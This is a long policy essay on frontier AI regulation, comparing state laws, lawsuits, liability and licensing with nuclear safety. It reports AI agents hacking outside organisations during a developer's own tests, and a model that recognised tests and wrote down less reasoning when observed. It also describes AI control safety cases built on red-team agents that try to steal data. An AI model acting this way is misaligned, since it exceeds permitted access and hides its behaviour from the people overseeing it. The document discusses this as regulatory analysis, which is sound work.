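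Lawsuits also expose companies to discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported in August that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to answer. Its internal records may then help other people sue, which gives managers a reason to fix known problems but also to put less in writing.

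For a nuclear plant's owner, the largest loss usually comes from a shutdown. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million, then its largest fine ever. The plant stood idle for two years, which cost the owner about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. Juries also convicted two former employees of misleading the agency. Under SB 53, by contrast, only the company can be fined, individual employees face no penalties, and no state official can halt a model.

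A halt might cost an AI company far more than a fine. A federal halt in June 2026 made two Anthropic models unavailable to most customers for about 18 days. If those models brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, which is only a guess, the company lost about $320 million at the revenue rate Reuters reported later that summer. This is 320 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

### Enforcement in the first year

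California had announced no enforcement action under SB 53 by the start of December 2026. The best-known complaint is still the Midas Project's February allegation that OpenAI violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it has not said publicly whether OpenAI violated SB 53.

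On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, mainly under law much older than SB 53. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. The office also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 also forbids this if the policies are part of a published framework, but the announcement does not mention the Act.

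The older laws probably suit the case better. The breach caused no known injury, so it may not count as a reportable incident under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety whether or not anyone was hurt. That law also offers stronger remedies. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and is seeking injunctions. An injunction could, for instance, require better isolation of test environments, which no official can order under SB 53.

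The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total can be large because courts sometimes count violations in the hundreds of thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

OpenAI objects that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations, but it isn't a defence to the specific charges. The nuisance claim may be harder to win. California courts have made paint companies pay to remove lead paint under nuisance law, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it found that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's agents attacked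 outside systems during the company's own tests, so California at least doesn't have to extend the doctrine to cover what customers did with a product.

CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes Bonta's case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida had sued in June for negligence and other claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

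Meta's August 2026 settlement suggests what such lawsuits can achieve. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle states' claims that its social networks harmed children, and it accepted default time limits for young users and an independent auditor. But many of those states had sued in October 2023, nearly three years earlier. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so a court order could arrive long after the model that prompted it was out of use.

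### Suing for harm

Victims can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general may seek its fines. They have to rely on ordinary state law, usually a negligence claim, and must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, which was its most controversial provision, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*.

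Causation is often the hardest part of a liability claim to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist group has a 10 percent chance of making a working weapon without AI and a 15 percent chance with a model's help. The model increases the number of attacks by half, but of every 15 attacks by groups that had its help, ten would have happened anyway. A civil court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and the chance that the model caused any one of these attacks is only one in three. The developer would win every lawsuit unless the model had more than doubled the chance of an attack or there was evidence of exactly how it had helped.

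People harmed by radiation have the same problem, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against about 2,000 people who blamed Three Mile Island for their illnesses, because they couldn't show they had received enough radiation. An appeals court reopened most of the cases, but none succeeded.

AI claims are further complicated because the direct cause of harm is usually a criminal's act, and courts often hold the criminal alone responsible unless the crime was foreseeable. The developer may also have no record of what happened if the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately. CNA counted more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs will have to show what a chatbot contributed to the shooting.

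The Hugging Face breach is a much easier case because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during OpenAI's test, and the company has the logs. Liability is therefore likely to work better against accidents in a developer's own systems than against misuse by its customers.

A safety law can make negligence easier to prove even if it gives victims no right to sue. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies create a record that judges and juries can use to decide what counts as reasonable care. If five developers test their models with safeguards removed and a sixth doesn't, a lawyer can show the jury the other five developers' policies. If a developer skipped a test that its own policy required, many state courts would treat that violation of the law as evidence of negligence, provided the legislature meant the law to prevent that kind of harm. The victim would still have to show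 that running the test would have prevented the harm.

A developer can cite its compliance or a good audit in its defense, but neither rules out liability. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* of 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had heard the weather forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers that all neglect the same test.

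Liability also adds no further deterrence once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer worth $500 billion has no more to lose from an accident that costs $5 trillion than from one that costs $500 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases if the same failure could easily have caused a disaster too large for the company to pay for. The Hugging Face breach would be an obvious candidate. This would be difficult because the jury would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and experts disagree about that by very large factors.

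### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors in 1957. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a severe accident, and companies were reluctant to build plants that could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act created a compensation system that now has two layers.

The first layer is ordinary insurance. The owner of each large reactor site must buy $500 million of cover, the most that private insurers offer. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute to a second layer, whoever was at fault. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year, plus a 5 percent surcharge if legal costs require it. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion.

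The owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but hasn't committed to any amount. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence, but they still have to prove that the radiation injured them. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

American owners have never had to pay into the second layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. The 2011 Fukushima accident is a better guide to the worst case, since the plant's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, around four times the American limit. The cap is a subsidy because the public bears the risk of the largest accidents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, but that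 estimate depends on severe accidents being very rare.

A mutual pool could work for AI. If six developers shared a pool of $15 billion, each would owe up to $2.5 billion after a catastrophe, which is two weeks' revenue for the company in the earlier example. Developers now mostly lack a financial reason to worry about their competitors' safety, and a pool would give them one. They might insist on inspecting one another, as nuclear plant owners do, or on excluding a member that took too many risks. The pool would still be small relative to the harms in question. US agencies commonly value a life saved at about $13 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, so about 1,200 deaths would exhaust the pool.

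The cap on liability is much harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear owners received it along with strict licensing, and insurers could inspect the plants and study decades of minor faults to set their prices. AI developers don't need a license, and insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes. Developers also don't seem to need the cap, since they have raised enormous sums without one. A legislature could require the insurance and the pool while leaving liability unlimited.

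### The order of December 2025

All of these state remedies depend on how far the federal government lets states regulate AI. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same subject. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It made states with onerous laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) recorded opposition from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order can't block the states.

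The president's executive order can't displace state law by itself, because it only instructs his own officials. A federal statute can displace state law, and so can an agency rule that a statute authorises. The order could still discourage states from regulating through the threat of lawsuits and lost federal funding.

The federal preemption effort has so far achieved little against the frontier laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May that the Commerce Department's review and other steps had stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement saying that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws,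 as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

Colorado's AI Act, which covers how companies use AI in decisions about people, was the only state law that changed under this pressure. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed, though Colorado legislators and businesses had been arguing about the Act since 2024. As of the start of December, there were no public reports that the Justice Department had sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws.

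A 2023 Supreme Court decision would make it difficult for the administration to argue in such a lawsuit that a state law burdens interstate commerce because it affects companies across the country. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

A challenge based on companies' own rights might have a better chance of succeeding. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that forced disclosure destroys its trade secrets. SB 53 is less vulnerable to that argument because developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

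### The FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can settle the matter, and the leading bill has changed direction once. It began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The main duties and the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

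Lawmakers split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 July. Like the state laws, it covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and requires frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size.

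As introduced, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three frontier laws, which Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize". The bill would leave in place laws that apply to every business and rules for companies that merely use AI.

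On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that includes what she calls "floor preemption". The federal Act would override state laws that protect the public less than it does and leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

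The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass the bill in the House, but they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. So Obernolte's support still matters, and he may well ask for stronger preemption in return.

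### Two Supreme Court cases about reactors

Nuclear law shows how Congress and the courts have divided regulation between the federal government and the states. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, but only because California gave an economic reason, that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close and leave its customers with the cost. The Court held that Congress had reserved radiological safety almost entirely to the federal government, so a state could not ban plants over fears about radiation.

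The other case concerned Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 she found that she and her apartment were contaminated with plutonium, and she died in a car crash a few days later. Her father sued on behalf of her estate. A jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination, mostly for her injuries, and $10 million to punish the company.

Kerr-McGee argued that a state jury could not punish it for conduct that the federal government regulated. In 1984 the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority admitted some tension in barring a state from regulating nuclear safety while letting its juries punish unsafe plants. But it found that Congress had accepted this tension, partly because Congress had assumed in the Price-Anderson Act that victims could sue under state law. Kerr-McGee settled two years later for $1.38 million.

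Together the cases leave safety standards to the federal government and damages largely to the states. The FRONTIER Act would leave the states a similar role in damages, since it preserves state laws that apply to every business. Bonta's case against OpenAI could probably continue under the Act.

Later nuclear cases show a risk in this arrangement. After Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, victims could still sue, but several federal appeals courts held that a plant's owner was not negligent if it had kept within federal radiation limits. If Congress passes a law with weak duties for AI developers, courts might similarly accept compliance as proof of reasonable care. The law could prevent this by stating that compliance is relevant evidence but not a complete defence.

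### One national rule or several state rules

The nuclear cases only weakly support removing state AI laws now. Congress gave the federal government control of reactor safety and the power to license and inspect every plant, so a stronger regulator took over the authority the states lost. No federal statute yet imposes requirements on frontier developers comparable to those in SB 53. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who is open to preemption, said state rules can't "simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

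There are good arguments for one national rule. Each state that writes its own law needs experts, who are scarce, and a federal agency can use classified information that a state can't. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

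Those numbers also cover AI laws of every kind. The three frontier laws share most of their text, and where they differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden of these three laws is therefore small now, though it could grow if other states passed conflicting rules.

State laws have also given Congress a model. The June draft's definition of catastrophic risk and its revenue threshold closely resemble California's. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argues that states serve as laboratories when the federal government does not act. Learning from these experiments requires comparing their results, but California's law has been in force for eleven months and the others have not yet taken effect. A ban on new state rules would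 prevent that comparison just as it was becoming possible.

A federal floor would keep most of the benefits of both approaches, but its wording could cause years of litigation. Suppose the federal Act covered many kinds of incident but allowed 15 days to report them, while a state law covered few but allowed only 72 hours. It isn't obvious which protects the public more. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, so that the wider federal definition and the shorter state deadline both applied. It could also name an agency to settle disputes, so developers wouldn't have to wait for a court.

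In September 2026, Bonta and 24 other attorneys general asked Congress to let state officials enforce any new federal AI law alongside their own laws. Enforcement of the federal law would then depend less on one administration's willingness to act. State attorneys general already enforce several federal consumer laws, and those from both parties have sued OpenAI. Developers might face several investigations of the same incident, but Congress could limit that by requiring states to notify the federal agency first and barring duplicate fines.

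## Approval before operation: licences and safety cases

Fines and lawsuits come after a company has broken a rule or hurt someone. A nuclear reactor's owner must convince the regulator that the plant is safe before running it, and may not run it if the evidence is inconclusive. An AI developer with inconclusive evidence may still release its model under all three state laws and under its agreements with the national institutes.

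Most federal proposals would also leave the burden of proof on the government. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development only after officials identify an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft federal bill is narrower. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reported that only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt and only federal judges in Washington could order one.

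In June 2026, Amodei said that frontier models should have to pass mandatory tests "like airplanes" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). An airliner can't carry passengers until its maker has shown that it meets the rules, so the comparison implies a much heavier burden on developers than his company's draft bill would impose.

### How a reactor gets its licence

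Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia is one of two reactors that have gone through the newer American licensing system from application to operation. Southern Nuclear, its owner's nuclear subsidiary, applied for a licence in March 2008. The NRC had already approved a version of the reactor's design, so Southern Nuclear could rely on that approval for the standard parts of the plant.

The main document in an application is the safety analysis report. In it, the applicant describes the plant and lists the accidents it must survive, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe or an earthquake of a certain strength. The applicant then calculates what would happen in each accident and shows that the results stay within the NRC's limits. NRC staff check the calculations, repeat some of them with their own computer models, and send written questions. An independent committee of engineers and scientists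 reviews the staff's conclusions, and the agency holds a public hearing. The applicant pays for the staff's time by the hour.

The NRC's commissioners approved the Vogtle licence four to one in February 2012. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would apply the lessons of the March 2011 Fukushima accident.

The licence allowed Southern Nuclear to build the reactor but not to load the fuel. It listed nearly 400 inspections and tests and the result the finished plant had to achieve in each. In August 2022 the NRC confirmed that the plant had achieved every required result. Workers loaded the fuel that October and raised the power in stages, with more tests at each stage, until the reactor entered commercial service in July 2023. The licence still limits how the plant runs. If an emergency pump breaks, for example, the operators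 typically have a few days to repair it before they must shut the reactor down.

Older American reactors needed one permit to build and a separate licence to operate, so an owner could spend billions before learning whether it could use the plant. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never entered commercial service, largely because state and local governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan. An AI developer would have the same problem if a government set its conditions only after an expensive training run.

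### Defence in depth and probabilistic risk assessment

Reactor designers assume that any single safeguard can fail, so they use defence in depth: several layers of protection, each of which should work even if the others don't. The fuel sits inside sealed metal tubes, the tubes sit inside a thick steel vessel, and the vessel sits inside a containment building. Other systems are designed to prevent faults, cool the reactor after a fault, and protect the public if cooling fails. At Three Mile Island the fuel tubes failed but the containment building held, which is the main reason little radiation escaped.

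The layers help much less if one event can disable several of them. For example, if three independent layers each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. Adding a one in 10,000 chance of a flood that disables all three would make a complete failure about a hundred times more likely. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted.

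Engineers estimate such chances with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the faults that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and add up the sequences that end in damage to the reactor's core:

core-damage frequency = sum of (frequency of first fault × probability that the later safeguards fail)

For example, a plant might lose its outside electricity once in 20 years. If the emergency generators then fail one time in 1,000, and staff fail to restore power soon enough in one of ten such cases, this sequence of failures has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 200,000 a year. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of sequences.

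In 1975, the first large assessment of reactor risk, which Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, after reviewers found that the study understated its uncertainty. The Three Mile Island accident, two months later, began with a minor fault and a small loss of coolant. The study had ranked such accidents as a greater risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had focused, so its ranking was useful even though its overall estimate was unreliable.

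The NRC now uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for core damage. The world has slightly more than 400 power reactors. If each met that benchmark exactly, core damage would occur on average once every 25 years (400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 times a year). The real record is somewhat worse, at about one in 4,000 reactor-years. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima).

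Vogtle's designers calculated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 2 million per reactor per year. Four hundred such reactors would average one core damage accident every 5,000 years, so operating experience can't confirm the number in anyone's lifetime. Confidence in it comes from testing the parts and knowing how they interact.

### Detailed rules and the British safety case

American regulators write many of their requirements as precise limits. After a pipe break, for example, a plant's emergency cooling must keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 degrees Celsius. An applicant knows what it has to prove, and two reviewers should reach the same answer. But regulators wrote these rules for water-cooled reactors, so designs that use other coolants need exemptions or new rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and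 decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

In Britain, the operator has more freedom to choose how to make its plant safe, but must justify the choice in a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence and can refuse permission for an important step if the case is weak. The operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 court decision, this means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

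Suppose a backup pump would halve the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 40 years the pump would save 0.2 lives on average, worth £400,000 at £2 million a life. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it is more than ten times the benefit, the operator must install the pump if it costs less than £4 million. The law doesn't fix the multiple, so operators and regulators argue about it.

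The American and British systems overlap, since American applicants must also prove their plants safe and British regulators publish numerical targets. The British approach suits a new technology better because it can work before anyone has written a detailed rulebook, but it depends heavily on the honesty and skill of whoever writes the safety case.

Safety cases can miss serious hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a year after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An AI company that had already announced a launch date could easily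 make the same mistake of assuming its system was safe.

### What a safety case for a model would contain

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about development as well as deployment, and says it could also inform decisions about internal use.

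A safety case starts with a specific claim, such as that 500 employees can use a model to write software for three months without a serious risk that it escapes the company's control. It then divides the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions. It should also specify which observations would show the argument is wrong, so the company knows when to stop.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument for a safety case. One is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. UK AISI researchers published a template for applying this argument to cyberattacks, in which a model's failure at simpler hacking tasks is evidence that it would fail at a dangerous attack. This was the easiest argument to make in 2024, but a developer can hardly use it for a model that takes over a whole simulated network.

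The developer can instead argue that its controls would stop the model even if the model tried to cause harm. Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched such a case in 2025 for an AI agent working inside a company. A red team builds a version of the agent that deliberately tries to steal data, and the developer measures how often the controls catch it. The argument doesn't rely on the ordinary model revealing its intentions, but it does require the red team's agent to be at least as good at stealing data as the real one. A third argument, that the model can be trusted not to attempt harm, is the hardest to support with current methods.

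The closest thing to a published safety case for a real model is probably Anthropic's October 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had committed in its scaling policy to prepare an "affirmative case" about models with harmful goals, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and METR reviewed the argument. But Anthropic published the report five months after releasing the model, so it could not have informed anyone outside the company before the launch.

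OpenAI applied the idea earlier, at the training stage. On 29 September 2026 it published reinforcement learning guidelines based on alignment, containment and monitoring. They call for tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alert system that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, a developer should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover how a model is used after training.

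In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the full proposal would be far better than current practice but might still not be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. OpenAI still writes the case, reviews it and makes the decision. In the nuclear system, the regulator reviews the case and makes the decision.

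### The statistics of rare failures

A natural piece of evidence for a safety case is a long series of tests without a failure. Its value depends on the number of tests. If a model fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

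upper bound on p ≈ 3/n, with 95 percent confidence

To show that a model fails less than once in a million runs, a developer needs three million runs without a failure. Even a rate of one in a million may not be reassuring, because if customers' agents carried out ten million tasks a day, they would fail ten times a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Upper bound if only half the runs are informative |
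|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a developer runs each of 3,000 tasks a thousand times, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, the developer has only 3,000 independent results. The bound is then 1 in 1,000, even though there were 3 million runs.

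The tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and then restored limited use. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for requests that make a model fail, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to what they will find.

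The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. If a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, only the other half provide evidence, and the developer needs six million runs for the same bound. Even that figure assumes that the model behaves in unrecognised tests as it would in real use. If the model misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that its actions are real, and no test can supply that evidence, no number of clean runs can bound the failure rate.

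Developers can partly compensate by reading a model's written reasoning. But according to the same account, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. 80,000 Hours, which campaigns on AI risk, summarises the testers' work without giving their full results, so its figures warrant some caution. The statistical problem would remain even if Astra recognised far fewer tests.

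### Objections to licensing AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether frontier AI could be regulated the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines. As with reactors, the company must produce test results, which the regulator uses to decide whether to approve the product. This encourages companies to test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also want the regulator to trust them because they will need approval for their next products. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for such a system in AI may not yet exist but could develop.

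Critics' most serious objection to requiring approval is that nobody knows how to measure the risks. Drug regulators can look for liver damage and estimate how common it is, and reactor engineers know how steel and water behave at high temperatures. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will deceive its developer, and testers mostly look for failures that someone has already imagined. Banks had stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. The objection is a strong argument against an approval that claims to measure the total risk, but a weaker one for letting the developer proceed, since the developer can't measure the risk either.

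AI models also change after approval, unlike drug molecules. A developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and customers may connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes required a new approval. It could start with retraining that improved a dangerous capability and with new permissions, such as access to the internet. Customers' changes would be harder to supervise, because most customers know less about the model than its developer does.

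Approval at release would also come too late for some risks. A reactor without fuel can't melt down, so the NRC can make its last check after construction is finished. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the more capable one had reached any customer. An AI licence would therefore need conditions for training and internal use, which would involve the regulator in a company's daily research much more than drug approval does.

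Open-weight models are a particular problem because their developers can't recall them. A regulator can order a drug off the market, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it. Thieves can also copy a model that failed its review, whereas a drug that is never sold does little harm. This is a reason to require stronger evidence before an open release, but a US licence would not bind a developer in China. Carpenter and Ezell think countries would need to coordinate their rules more closely than they do for medicines. They also point out that Europe's drug rules were once weaker than America's and later became stricter, so high standards in one country don't always drive companies to another.

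Approval may also be too slow. The NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle, while OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes the political system as very slow. Much of a reactor review concerns a particular site and a design that will operate for decades, so an AI review could be shorter. A regulator could also approve a company's testing and containment methods once, then check only what was new about each model. But if the regulator needed six months to understand a new kind of agent, it would have to delay the model for that long or approve it without understanding it.

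*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concerned weapons, arms races or international institutions, which have little to do with reactor licences. The works on domestic safety rules were newer and fairly optimistic. They recommended, for example, that developers show that risks stay below limits set in advance. The optimism partly reflects how Hatz chose the works, since she included only those that sought lessons from the nuclear field, and researchers who think the comparison is useless would seldom write such works.

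Hatz lists differences similar to those that trouble Carpenter and Ezell, including software that is hard to monitor, the speed of AI progress, and disagreement about the risks. But she argues that a comparison can be useful without providing a policy to copy. If a nuclear rule would fail for AI, knowing why is also informative. For instance, drug approval makes it obvious that AI models need to be checked before release, but the need for checks during training becomes clear only when one asks what corresponds to loading fuel into a reactor.

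### Licensing and the cost of nuclear power

Opponents of AI licensing often warn that licensing would do to AI what it did to nuclear power. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. The NRC changed its rules while many of them were under construction, so owners had to redo finished work and pay interest on loans in the meantime. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its design for the NRC's review.

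Devanney, the critic of the NRC, blames the principle, similar to the British test, that radiation should be as low as reasonably achievable. He argues that whenever nuclear power gets cheaper, this principle lets regulators demand more safety until the savings are gone. This is a reasonable worry about any rule that doesn't set a level at which a plant is safe enough.

But other causes were also important. Orders for new American reactors fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy safety inspectors, so soft costs can't be fully separated from the costs of safety regulation. The same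 study found that the cost of containment buildings had more than doubled by 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

South Korea also licenses its reactors, and Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that its construction costs had fallen over time. Critics have questioned the Korean figures, which came from the state-owned utility. The country also discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Still, its experience suggests that licensing alone doesn't make reactors unaffordable. Korean companies built similar designs repeatedly, while American companies built many different ones under changing rules.

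Vogtle's cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, mostly after the NRC had licensed the design. Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction, and workers had to redo defective work. Licensing therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of American nuclear costs, but far from all of them.

For a large AI company, the fee for a review would matter much less than the delay. NuScale's $500 million is about three days' revenue for a company that earns $65 billion a year. The same cost could keep a new competitor out of the market. A government could reduce the harm by fixing a deadline for its decisions, charging small developers less, and not changing the rules for a training run already under way.

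### Burden of proof on the developer

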